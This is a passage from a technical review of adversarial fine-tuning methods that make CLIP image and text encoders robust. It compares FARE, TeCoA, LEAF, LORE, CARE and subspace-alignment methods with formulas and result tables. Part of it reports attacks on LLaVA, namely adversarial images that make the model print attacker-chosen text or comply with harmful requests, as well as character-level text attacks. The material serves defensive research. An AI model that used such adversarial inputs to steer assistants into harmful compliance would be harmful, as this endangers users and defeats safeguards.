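| CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
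| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

FARE's advantage is clearer here than in classification. In LLaVA, FARE trained at 4/255 beats both TeCoA encoders on clean images and at both attack budgets. The exceptions are small. In OpenFlamingo, FARE trained at 2/255 is 1.4 points behind TeCoA under the stronger attack. In LLaVA, the more robust TeCoA encoder does slightly better under attack on the VQAv2 question-answering task.

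Even with the best encoder, LLaVA loses well over half of its clean score at 4/255, but it is much harder for an attacker to dictate the output. Undefended LLaVA printed the attacker's text in all 150 attempts, while no attempt at 2/255 succeeded against either FARE or TeCoA. At 4/255, three attempts succeeded against FARE trained at 2/255, five against TeCoA trained at 2/255 and none against the encoders trained at 4/255. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. With 500 steps, the success rate against undefended LLaVA at 2/255 was 59.3%, so a shorter test would have made even the original model look partly robust.

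LLaVA is also less likely to report objects that aren't in the picture when it uses FARE than when it uses TeCoA. On POPE, a test of such errors, it scored 84.5 with CLIP, 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA, the latter two trained at 2/255. FARE and TeCoA were about equally effective against images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At an attack budget of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests with CLIP, 15 with FARE and 14 with TeCoA, the latter two trained at 4/255. Without an attack, the counts were 12, 13 and 14. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and say it may overestimate robustness.

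FARE trains on a different output from the one LLaVA uses, so it is somewhat surprising that the replacement works so well. ViT-L/14 produces a vector, or token, for each patch and a class token that represents the whole image. FARE's loss uses only the class token, while LLaVA reads the tokens from the second-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all tokens in early experiments, but this took more memory and brought no improvement. However, *VEAttack* (2025) argues that an attack on the class token disturbs the patch tokens much less than a direct attack on them would. FARE therefore probably trains against weaker disturbances of the patch tokens than an attacker could produce.

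Encoders trained for robustness on a larger scale can do much better than FARE. In one test in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), LLaVA with FARE's encoder scored 66.72 on clean images and 44.70 under attack at 2/255. With the larger robust encoder, it scored 68.02 and 59.92. FARE's main practical advantage over this approach is that it needs only two passes over ImageNet to make an existing model more robust.

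### The training budget as a control

FARE has no weight that balances accuracy against robustness, so Schlarmann and colleagues adjust the balance through the perturbation budget used in training. Raising it from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers LLaVA's clean score by 6.1 points and raises its score under attack at 4/255 by 6.2. In zero-shot classification, the same change lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points and raises robust accuracy at 4/255 by 11.9. With ViT-B/32, FARE trained at 1/255 kept 60.5% clean accuracy on unseen datasets, compared with 64.1% for CLIP, but had only 2.9% robust accuracy at 4/255. Training at 4/255 gave 48.6% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy.

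The embeddings show the same trade-off. When the training budget doubles from 2/255 to 4/255, the mean squared drift of clean images rises from 32.7 to 47.6, while the drift under attack at 4/255 falls from 103.9 to 81.9. A larger budget requires the encoder to give the same embedding to images that differ more, so fine detail affects the embedding less. This would explain why reading declines most in LLaVA. With FARE trained at 4/255, the score on TextVQA, the reading test, falls by a quarter, from 37.1 to 27.6, while the main captioning score falls by about a ninth.

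A larger training budget is useful only against large attacks. Against attacks at 2/255, it raises FARE's robust accuracy on unseen datasets by just 2.8 points. In OpenFlamingo, it lowers the score under the same attack from 19.7 to 18.4, so the encoder trained at 2/255 is better both with and without the attack. TeCoA's zero-shot robust accuracy at 2/255 also falls, from 43.6% to 42.3%. Robust accuracy can fall because a model that misclassifies more clean images has fewer correct predictions to defend.

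The learning rate has a similar effect. With ViT-B/32 and a training budget of 4/255, a rate ten times higher raised FARE's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 from 29.6% to 34.2%, but lowered clean accuracy on unseen datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate. Both settings control the drift of clean embeddings only indirectly, whereas later methods constrain it explicitly.

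### Attacks on the text

FARE leaves the text encoder unchanged, but an attacker may also be able to alter text, such as a search query or a prompt for an image generator. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked CLIP's class prompts by changing one word, usually the class name. Accuracy fell from 88.56% to 79.74% on CIFAR-10's ten classes and from 59.16% to 13.65% on ImageNet's thousand. TeCoA's training on attacked images gave no protection against this text attack on unseen datasets.

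It is debatable whether such a change counts as an attack, because replacing the class name can change what the prompt means. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, avoid word replacements for this reason and defend against changes to single characters. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein efficient adversarial finetuning), takes its name from the Levenshtein distance $d$, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The loss is FARE's with texts in place of images:

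$$L_{text}(t)=\max_{d(t,t')\le k}\|g(t')-g_0(t)\|_2^2$$

Here $g_0$ is the original text encoder, and the main models use $k=1$. Text has no small continuous steps, so PGD can't search for the worst change. LEAF uses a search in two rounds:

1. Choose 50 random positions in the sentence, each either a character or a gap between characters. Put a space at each position in turn and keep the position where this raises the loss most.
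2. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the one that raises the loss most.

Both rounds of LEAF's attack process a whole batch of sentences in parallel. Attacking 128 sentences takes 3.2 seconds, compared with 15.2 seconds for the fastest version of Charmer, an existing character-level attack. Models trained for one pass with LEAF's attack were nearly as robust as those trained with Charmer (59.8% compared with 60.2%).

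Changing a single character can also change a sentence's meaning, as when "bear" becomes "beer" or "stop" becomes "shop". During training, LEAF therefore accepts a change only if it leaves the sentence with fewer English words, which in practice means the change has to turn a word into a non-word.

LEAF trains on 80,000 captions and no images, using one graphics processor. FARE and LEAF each keep their embeddings near the original positions, so their encoders can be trained separately and still match when combined. The table shows all four combinations of original and retrained encoders for ViT-L/14. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and the classifier compares each article with one picture per topic.

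| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | AG News, clean | AG News, one character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| FARE | CLIP | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| CLIP | LEAF | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each robust encoder protects only the type of input it encodes, either images or text. Adding LEAF to FARE raises accuracy on attacked text by 18.7 points but lowers ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points on clean images and 1.6 points on attacked ones. With the larger ViT-H/14, accuracy does not fall on clean images but falls by 2.1 points on attacked ones.

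Robustness to altered text remains partial. On SST-2, which labels film-review sentences as positive or negative, the robust pair raised accuracy under a one-character attack from 6.8% to 23.2%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing. The attack in these classification tests was allowed to form new words, so some altered sentences may have changed meaning.

### The cost of robust text for images

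The strength of the text attack during training acts as a control in the same way as FARE's pixel budget. Abad Rocamora and colleagues varied it with FARE's image encoder fixed:

| Training attack on text | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | AG News, one character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| 10 tries per round, no new words | 74.8% | 46.3% | 59.9% |
| 50 tries per round, no new words | 72.6% | 46.0% | 63.2% |
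| 50 tries per round, any change | 65.5% | 42.0% | 66.3% |
| 50 tries per round, any two changes | 53.3% | 30.5% | 67.8% |

Using ten tries per round raises accuracy on attacked text by 15.4 points, most of the total gain, without lowering clean ImageNet accuracy. Moving from there to the strongest attack adds another 7.9 points on text but lowers accuracy on clean images by 21.5 points.

The rule against new words matters so much because the training targets conflict without it. The loss trains the encoder to place "a photo of a beer" where "a photo of a bear" was, while a caption about beer trains it to do the opposite. A compromise between these targets places the two embeddings closer together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that stronger training attacks did reduce the average distance between the texts of ten ImageNet classes. Unlike a shift common to all the texts, this reduction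 removes differences that classification depends on.

Across 13 other image datasets, replacing both encoders of ViT-L/14 lowered mean clean accuracy from 71.6% to 66.3% and raised robust accuracy at 2/255 from zero to 41.3%. The 5.3-point loss in clean accuracy is no larger than the 6.1 points FARE alone lost in the earlier tests. Larger models didn't solve the problem with satellite images, on which ViT-H/14's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 34.4%.

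The methods also work for retrieval, where the model ranks photographs by their similarity to a query. Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed two characters of each query to bring its embedding closer to that of an unrelated sentence. With the original ViT-L/14, the correct photograph came first for 49.1% of clean queries and 30.7% of altered ones. With robust versions of both encoders, it came first for 48.7% and 40.2%. The larger ViT-g/14 gained about as much on altered queries but lost 4.7 points on clean ones.

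*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) independently tested LEAF's ViT-H/14 text encoder on 190 video-search queries and about a million video frames. The encoder was among the most stable of the seven models when typing errors were added or punctuation was changed, but paraphrasing a query or reducing it to its keywords still changed the ranking considerably. LEAF does not train on either of these last two kinds of change, and both usually alter far more than one character.

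Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not study attacks on the image and the text together. The bound on cosine similarity applies to each encoder separately, so the two limits add up. If an image embedding and a text embedding, each of length 10, both move by 1, their similarity can change by up to 0.4, compared with 0.2 if only one moves. Zhou and colleagues trained against both kinds of attack by aligning attacked images with clean class names and attacked class names with clean images. On 14 datasets not used in training, their method averaged 21.9% accuracy under a combined attack, compared with 20.5% for TeCoA and 4.8% for CLIP.

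## Setting the balance inside the training objective: LORE and CARE

LORE (Lagrangian-optimized robust embeddings) adds to FARE's loss an explicit limit on how far clean embeddings may drift. CARE (collaborative adversarial robustness fine-tuning using embedding alignment) trains one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's, and averages their weights. The LORE and CARE papers both report better clean and robust accuracy than FARE.

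Training FARE at many budgets and plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy gives a curve, and changing the budget moves a model along it. Such a result could mean that the new method only moves along this curve or that it shifts the curve. It shifts the curve if it is more robust than any FARE model with the same clean accuracy and comparable training. Beating one FARE model on both measures is weaker evidence, because longer training or a different learning rate might have improved that model too.

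### LORE's limit on clean drift

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, keep FARE's loss and add a constraint. With $f$ for the encoder in training and $f_0$ for the original, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

for almost every training image $x$. The tolerance $\rho$ limits the squared drift of a clean embedding to a fraction of its squared length.

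Training can't enforce a separate constraint for every image exactly, so LORE turns the constraints into a weighted term:

$$\max_\omega\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L_{FARE}(x)+\lambda_\omega(x)\big(\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2-\rho\,\|f_0(x)\|_2^2\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda_\omega(x)$ is a Lagrange multiplier. A small two-layer network with parameters $\omega$ computes it from the image's original embedding, and its last step makes the output positive. For each batch, training goes through three steps:

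1. Run PGD once to find the attacked images.
2. Update the encoder five times to lower the whole expression.
3. Update the multiplier network once to raise it.

If an image's embedding has drifted beyond the tolerance, the term in brackets is positive, and the last step increases the weight for that image and others like it. If the embedding is within the tolerance, the weight falls, and training can put more emphasis on robustness.

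For ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, LORE uses $\rho=0.1$ at the smaller training budgets and 0.2 at the larger ones. At $\rho=0.1$, an embedding of length 10 may move by up to 3.2, enough to turn it by about 18 degrees. Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that no cosine similarity can then change by more than $2\sqrt\rho$, or 0.63. Like FARE's bound, this is too loose to protect the cat photograph's margin of 0.03. Protecting it would require a $\rho$ of about 0.002 for two class texts with a cosine of 0.761, which is fifty times smaller than 0.1.

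In practice, $\rho$ controls the balance between robust and clean accuracy. In a series of LORE models trained at 2/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Khodabandeh and colleagues found that raising $\rho$ increased robust accuracy from below 10% to roughly 25%, while clean accuracy fell only from 72% to 70%. The models were tested on the classes used in training, though, and clean accuracy usually falls more on unseen datasets.

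### How a constraint differs from a fixed penalty

A simpler way to limit drift is to add it to FARE's loss with a fixed weight:

$$L_{FARE}(x)+\lambda\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss on attacked images must fall to justify one more unit of clean drift. With $\lambda=0.5$, it must fall by more than half a unit. The resulting drift depends on the encoder, the data and the attack budget, and can be measured only after a full training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from another problem, in which half of a network's parameters had to be set to zero. Finding a suitable fixed weight took seven training runs, while a constrained method can reach the same target in one.

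A fixed weight can also miss some compromises. Suppose three encoders have a clean drift of 0, 5 and 10 and a loss under attack of 10, 6 and 0. With a weight of $\lambda$ on drift, their totals are $10$, $6+5\lambda$ and $10\lambda$. The middle encoder beats the one with no drift only if $\lambda$ is below 0.8, and beats the one with the most drift only if $\lambda$ is above 1.2, so no weight selects it, although a drift limit of 5 does. As Ramirez and colleagues explain, this happens wherever the trade-off curve is not convex, and with neural networks one can't rule that out in advance.

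They also accept that a penalty may be better when a quantity is a preference rather than a strict requirement. Clean drift is arguably a preference, since nothing outside the experiment requires a limit of 0.1. Khodabandeh and colleagues used tolerances from 0.01 for CIFAR-10 to 0.2 for some CLIP encoders, so LORE still needs tuning, although the tolerance has a clearer meaning than the weight it replaces.

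If LORE used a single multiplier for all images, it would update the encoder as a fixed penalty does once the multiplier settled. A single multiplier also constrains only the average drift. When compared with the multiplier network, it gave about the same clean accuracy but clearly lower robust accuracy. Any advantage LORE has over a well-chosen fixed penalty therefore probably comes from weighting images differently or from changing the weight during training.

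### What happens early in training

FARE's clean accuracy drops sharply near the start of training when the perturbation budget is large, especially at 8/255 and 10/255. This probably happens because the encoder still places attacked images very far from their targets, and it can reduce the loss quickly by giving all images similar embeddings. Attacks have little effect on embeddings that barely depend on the input. The encoder never recovers some of the knowledge it loses in this drop.

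In LORE, the multiplier network produces high weights in the first steps, which keeps the clean embeddings closer to their original positions. Their drift still exceeds the tolerance at first, then falls below it. FARE's loss already limits clean drift somewhat, so LORE's extra constraint matters most when the loss under attack is large.

LORE can score much higher than FARE. With ViT-B/16 trained at 8/255 on ImageNet-100, FARE ended with 26.5% clean accuracy and LORE with 70.5%. Under attack at 2/255, they scored 17.0% and 48.5%. FARE lost both accuracy and robustness because its training failed, not because it traded one for the other. A slower increase in the learning rate might also have prevented this failure.

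### LORE against FARE

The main comparison uses ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet, the same 13 unseen datasets as the FARE experiments, and the two PGD-based members of AutoAttack.

| Training budget | Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | FARE | 60.0% | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 1/255 | LORE | 60.5% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| 2/255 | FARE | 54.1% | 26.7% | 9.4% |
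| 2/255 | LORE | 57.0% | 29.6% | 10.8% |
| 4/255 | FARE | 44.7% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | LORE | 50.2% | 35.0% | 22.5% |
| 10/255 | FARE | 28.0% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| 10/255 | LORE | 41.2% | 30.3% | 22.5% |

LORE is ahead at every budget, and its lead in clean accuracy grows from half a point to 13.2 points. It also has a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than FARE. At a clean accuracy of 57.0%, LORE has 29.6% robust accuracy at 2/255, compared with about 22% on a straight line between the FARE models trained at 1/255 and 2/255. However, the constraint applies only to ImageNet photographs, and training with LORE at 2/255 still lowers accuracy on satellite images from 46.1% to 23.0%.

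The gains vary with the type of encoder. On ImageNet-100, with training and attack both at 4/255, LORE raises ViT-B/16's accuracy from 58.1% to 71.5% on clean images and from 19.0% to 34.7% under attack. For ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, the gains are 2.9 points on clean images and 7.6 points under attack. With the small version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, clean accuracy rises by 8.1 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.4 points.

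But the FARE models in this comparison are weaker than the original ones. In FARE's own experiments, which used the same type of encoder, datasets and attacks, the model trained at 4/255 had 48.6% clean accuracy, 33.7% under attack at 2/255 and 21.9% at 4/255. LORE leads that model by 1.6, 1.3 and 0.6 points, compared with 5.5, 4.9 and 4.3 points for the weaker version. For training at 1/255, the lead almost disappears. LORE has 60.5% clean accuracy and 3.0% under attack at 4/255, while the original FARE model has 60.5% and 2.9%.

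The number of weight updates may explain why. The LORE experiments used batches of 448 images on each of eight GPUs. If each update combined all eight batches, two passes over ImageNet would give FARE only about 700 updates, compared with about 20,000 in its original experiments. LORE makes five updates per attacked batch, so it would have made about 3,500. Khodabandeh and colleagues also found that making three or five updates per batch instead of one improved LORE's clean and robust accuracy.

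The timing results partly answer this objection, because they compare the methods by minutes of training. On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, LORE reached 20% robust accuracy at 2/255 in 68 minutes and FARE in 86. With ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-100, however, LORE took 63 minutes to reach 35% and FARE took 40. The timings also leave out clean accuracy, so they don't show either method's trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

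The most direct evidence offered for a better curve is a plot on ImageNet-100 that compares LORE at five tolerances with the fixed penalty at five weights from 0 to 1. LORE is more robust at similar clean accuracy, but the same doubt about the number of updates applies. A fairer test would give both methods the same training time, tune the learning rate for each, cover a wider range of penalty weights, and compare the curves on unseen datasets. A second run could use the average multiplier that LORE learned as a fixed weight from the start. If that run matched LORE, the constraint would have found a good point on the penalty's curve without improving the curve itself. On present evidence, LORE makes training at large budgets much more stable, but its advantage over a well-trained FARE at 1/255 to 4/255 is small at best.

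### CARE's two experts

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) observes that TeCoA does better on ImageNet and FARE does better on unseen datasets. Its method, CARE, therefore trains two encoders, called experts, from the same CLIP weights. The Alignment expert learns to match attacked images with class texts, as in TeCoA. The Invariance expert learns to keep the embeddings of attacked images close to those of clean ones, as in FARE. Each training step has four parts.

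1. **Shared initial perturbation.** Five PGD steps look for one altered image $\tilde x$ that disturbs both experts. With $z_A$ for the Alignment expert's class scores and $f_I$ for the Invariance expert's image embedding, they maximise

$$\big[1-\cos(z_A(\tilde x),z_A(x))\big]+\big[1-\cos(f_I(\tilde x),f_I(x))\big]$$

2. **Separate attacks.** From this image, each expert runs five more PGD steps against its own loss, cross-entropy for the Alignment expert and squared distance for the Invariance expert.
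3. **Joint losses.** Each expert trains on its own attacked image, with an added term that draws it towards the other. The Alignment expert follows the Invariance expert's image embeddings, and the Invariance expert follows the Alignment expert's class scores.
4. **Averaging of weights.** A third encoder, which has no training loss of its own, moves slightly towards the average of the two experts:

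$$\theta_{CARE}\leftarrow\beta\,\theta_{CARE}+(1-\beta)\big[\gamma\,\theta_{Align}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{Inv}\big]$$

Only the third encoder is kept for use. With $\beta=0.999$, it is roughly an average over the last thousand of 20,000 steps. Setting $\gamma=0.5$ gives both experts equal weight. Unlike LORE's multiplier, $\gamma$ is fixed by hand and doesn't change with the amount of clean accuracy lost.

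The table gives results for ViT-L/14 trained at 4/255. The unseen columns average the usual 13 datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Unseen, clean | Unseen, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, trained alone | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| Alignment expert | 77.3% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 28.4% |
| FARE, trained alone | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |
| Invariance expert | 73.1% | 37.6% | 61.4% | 33.3% |
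| CARE | 78.1% | 47.1% | 62.2% | 34.5% |

The merged encoder outperforms both experts in three of the four columns, whereas a simple compromise would fall between them. In the fourth, robustness on ImageNet, only the Alignment expert does better. That expert does worse than ordinary TeCoA on unseen data, and Nguyen and colleagues think the Invariance expert's embeddings help it overfit to ImageNet.

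CARE's lead over FARE in average clean accuracy on unseen datasets depends on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it is about 14 points ahead. Without those two, CARE averages 58.8% and FARE 60.1%. CARE trails most on narrow categories, scoring 48.9% on cars against FARE's 63.8%, and 48.8% on flowers against 58.1%. Under attack at 4/255, CARE is still 1.1 points ahead without the CIFAR datasets. In LLaVA, it is slightly better than FARE at captioning clean images (84.2 against 82.0) but worse at answering questions about them (45.0 against 48.0).

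The figures for TeCoA and FARE are identical to those from FARE's original experiments, so the team apparently reused those models, which had been trained at a fifth of CARE's learning rate. The comparison with ViT-B/32 is fairer because Nguyen and colleagues retrained every method with the same settings at 4/255. On unseen datasets, CARE had 49.1% clean accuracy and 25.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 47.6% and 23.5% for FARE and 40.7% and 23.0% for TeCoA. On ImageNet, CARE had the highest clean accuracy of the three, at 61.1%, but its robust accuracy of 25.4% was below TeCoA's 28.6%.

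### What the merging adds

This is better evidence of a shifted curve than LORE's, at least on unseen data, but the cause could be simpler than cooperation between experts. Averaging a network's weights over many training steps often improves the network, and CARE is the only method in the comparison described as using weight averaging. CARE also takes 83 hours to train, compared with 48 for TeCoA and 50 for FARE.

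Mixing separately trained weights can also help. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports cases in which a mixture of two robust models, each trained against a different kind of attack, was more robust than either model alone. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), mixing weights specialised for clean images with weights specialised for attacked images gave a smooth trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, set by the mixing proportions. One pair of trained models can therefore be used to trace a whole reference curve with little extra computation.

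CARE's ablations, again with ViT-B/32, isolate some of its components. Without the shared initial perturbation, clean accuracy on unseen datasets falls from 49.1% to 47.2%, while robust accuracy stays almost the same, at 25.9%. Using the experts' own losses to find that perturbation raises clean accuracy to 50.6% but lowers robust accuracy to 24.1%, which looks like a move along the trade-off curve. In another variant, the experts don't learn from each other, and their weights are periodically replaced with the merged ones. This variant reaches 49.2% clean and 25.0% robust accuracy, so most of the gain on unseen data doesn't depend on the exchange between experts.

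To test whether training the experts together shifts the trade-off curve between robustness and accuracy, one could train TeCoA and FARE separately for 83 hours in total, average each one's weights over time, and mix the two sets of averaged weights in proportions from 0 to 1. Mixing in some of the original CLIP weights would extend the comparison towards higher clean accuracy. Joint training would account for the improvement if CARE lay above all these mixtures on unseen datasets, but if CARE lay among them, mixing separately trained encoders would work just as well.

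## Aligning groups and hierarchies of embeddings

TeCoA matches each attacked image with one class text embedding, and FARE matches it with one earlier image embedding. Two later methods match groups of embeddings instead. *Robustifying Zero Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* proposes alignment of subspaces (AoS), which groups each image with altered copies of itself and each prompt with its synonyms. A 2026 successor also groups the classes by arranging them in a tree.

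A weakness in TeCoA motivates the use of groups. Even when the AoS team trained TeCoA on both ImageNet images and augmentations (automatically altered copies), its accuracy fell faster on augmented test images than on ordinary ones as the attack budget grew. Averaging the outputs over several augmented copies at test time did not close the gap. The team concludes that training on images one at a time misses what related images have in common.

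### From a group to a subspace

A subspace contains every sum of multiples of some given vectors. One vector spans a line through the origin, and two vectors that don't lie on the same line span a plane. AoS makes 20 augmented copies of each image and turns the 21 embeddings, including the original image's, into a subspace as follows.

1. Stack the embeddings as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ and compute $\Sigma=\Phi\Phi^\top/\mathrm{tr}(\Phi\Phi^\top)$. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are directions at right angles to each other. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and give each direction's share of the group.
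2. Keep the $r$ directions with the largest shares as the columns of a matrix $U$. Multiplying a vector by $UU^\top$ projects it onto the subspace.
3. Compare two groups by the projection distance, the sum of squared differences between the entries of their projection matrices:

$$d^2=\|UU^\top-U'U'^\top\|_F^2$$

If each group has only one direction, this distance equals $2(1-s^2)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions. For the cat photograph in the earlier example, the distance is 1.84 to "cat" and 1.88 to "dog", so the ranking is the same as before.

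Computing eigenvectors is slow, and their gradients become unstable when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. AoS therefore uses an approximation called MaxExp, which needs only matrix multiplications:

$$\psi(\Sigma)=I-(I-\Sigma)^{\eta}\approx UU^\top$$

With $\eta=10$, an eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $1-(1-\lambda)^{10}$, which creates a soft cut-off between large and small eigenvalues. A direction with 50% of the eigenvalue total gets a weight of 0.999, one with 10% gets 0.65, and one with 1% gets 0.10.

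For a group of very similar embeddings, the subspace is almost a line. If 21 prompts have pairwise cosines of 0.95, their shared direction accounts for 95% of the total, and each of the other 20 directions has a weight of only about 0.02. Comparing such groups is close to comparing their averages. More varied augmentations give the other directions more weight.

The text groups contain the original prompt and 20 synonyms written by ChatGPT, such as "This is a picture of a cat". Each class also has a group of negated prompts, such as "This is not a photo of a cat". *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* also compares sets of vectors, but it uses optimal transport, which finds how to move one set onto another with the least total distance.

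 The class descriptions in that 2025 paper also come from a language model.

### The loss and the joint attack

Let $X$ be an image group, $T_k$ the synonym group for class $k$, and $T_y^-$ the negated prompts for the correct class. The probability of the correct class is

$$p_y=\frac{e^{-d^2(X,T_y)/\rho}}{e^{-d^2(X,T_y^-)/\rho}+\sum_k e^{-d^2(X,T_k)/\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is a temperature. AoS attacks the group with three PGD steps and uses every step in the loss, not just the last:

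$$L=\sum_{i=0}^{3}-\log p_y^{(i)}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,d^2(J_i,J_0)$$

Here $p_y^{(i)}$ is the probability after $i$ steps, and $J_i$ is the joint group of image embeddings and correct-class text embeddings at that point. The first sum trains the encoder to classify the clean group and all three attacked versions correctly. The second sum pulls each attacked group towards the clean one, with a larger weight $w_i$ for steps that changed the correct class's probability more. The main experiments use $\beta=3$. Raising $\beta$ makes the model more robust but lowers its clean accuracy.

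The intermediate steps of an attack help the encoder learn where an image starts to cross into another class. *Improving Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2025) uses them for the same reason, but aligns simplices (generalised triangles) formed from points along the attack's path.

During training, AoS attacks the text as well as the image. The text attack adds a tiny vector to the numerical representation of the prompt's context words, so PGD can search for it without replacing any words. If the attack moves the image embedding by $\Delta\mathbf{r}$ and the two class texts by $\Delta\mathbf{t}_y$ and $\Delta\mathbf{t}_k$, the margin changes by

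$$\Delta\mathbf{r}^\top(\mathbf{t}_y-\mathbf{t}_k)+(\mathbf{r}+\Delta\mathbf{r})^\top(\Delta\mathbf{t}_y-\Delta\mathbf{t}_k)$$

An image attack controls only the first term, while a joint attack controls both. Any image attack is also a joint attack that leaves the text unchanged, so the worst joint attack is at least as damaging as the worst image attack.

Harder training examples aren't always more useful. Zhou and colleagues considered aligning attacked images with attacked texts but rejected the idea because neither would provide useful guidance. AoS at least partly avoids this problem because its text encoder stays frozen, its text perturbations are very small, and its loss includes the clean groups.

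The evidence for a benefit against image attacks is mixed. On ImageNet, which Zhou and colleagues used for training, their method had 46.58% accuracy under an image attack, compared with 41.47% for TeCoA. On unseen datasets, TeCoA was slightly better. The AoS experiments don't include a run without the text attack, but in those for its hierarchical successor, attacking both inputs in training, rather than only the image, raised average clean and robust accuracy by about 0.9 points each.

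### Subspaces, augmentations and prompts

The AoS ablation adds the parts of the method one at a time. The results are averages over ImageNet and 14 unseen datasets for ViT-B/32, with training and test budgets of 1/255.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 37.62% |
| Subspaces, final attack step only | 57.11% | 39.29% |
| With intermediate steps | 58.64% | 40.73% |
| With attacked groups aligned to clean ones | 60.25% | 41.85% |
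| With negated prompts | 61.70% | 42.18% |

The first change introduces subspaces, augmentations, synonyms and the joint attack together. A test in the supplement to *Robustifying Zero Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* helps separate their effects by comparing the matrices $\Sigma$ directly, without turning them into subspaces, and keeping the rest of the method. This version reached 60.16% clean accuracy and 39.05% accuracy under AutoAttack.

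Of the 9.1 points of clean accuracy that AoS gains over TeCoA, 7.5 come from the augmentations, the prompts and the changes to the attack and loss, and the rest from the subspace geometry. The geometry matters more for robust accuracy, where it accounts for 3.1 of the 4.6 points gained. Exact subspaces did worse than the approximation, with 60.89% clean and 40.47% robust accuracy. The AoS paper attributes this to unstable gradients, though the soft cut-off may also be better in itself.

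Grouping the text embeddings matters a good deal. When the team kept the image subspaces but treated the prompts as separate points, the best version reached 59.38% clean accuracy and 38.67% under AutoAttack. The size of the groups matters less, since the full method still reached 60.55% clean accuracy and 40.89% under AutoAttack with five augmentations and five synonyms instead of 20 of each. TeCoA with the same augmentations, averaged prompts and joint attack would be a useful control, but the experiments don't include it.

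### A tree of classes

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, group classes into broader superclasses. For example, wolves are grouped under canines, then mammals, then animals. For ImageNet, this hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and has up to five levels above the original classes. Each superclass gets its own prompt and text embedding.

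The method represents the tree in a Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. General classes belong near the centre and specific ones near the surface. The number of branches in a tree can grow exponentially with depth, and so does the room in hyperbolic space as one moves outwards, so a tree fits with little distortion. To place a CLIP embedding $\mathbf{v}$ in the ball, the method keeps its direction and shortens its length to $\tanh\|\mathbf{v}\|$. The distance between two points is

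$$d(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\operatorname{arcosh}\left(1+\frac{2\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\|^2}{(1-\|\mathbf{u}\|^2)(1-\|\mathbf{v}\|^2)}\right)$$

Two points that are each 0.5 from the centre, in perpendicular directions, are 1.7 apart by this measure. If both move out to 0.95 in the same directions, the distance rises to 6.6, although the straight-line distance between them less than doubles.

The method averages the embeddings of the canine images in each training batch, because no photograph shows a canine in general. It uses a hyperbolic average, which lies closer to the centre than its inputs. For two points at right angles, each 0.8 from the centre, the hyperbolic average is 0.40 from the centre, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary average.

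### Attacks on superclasses

An ordinary attack on a photograph of a wolf succeeds if the model labels it a fox, which is also a canine. An attack at the next level of the hierarchy raises the loss over the superclass names, so it has to push the image out of the canine group.

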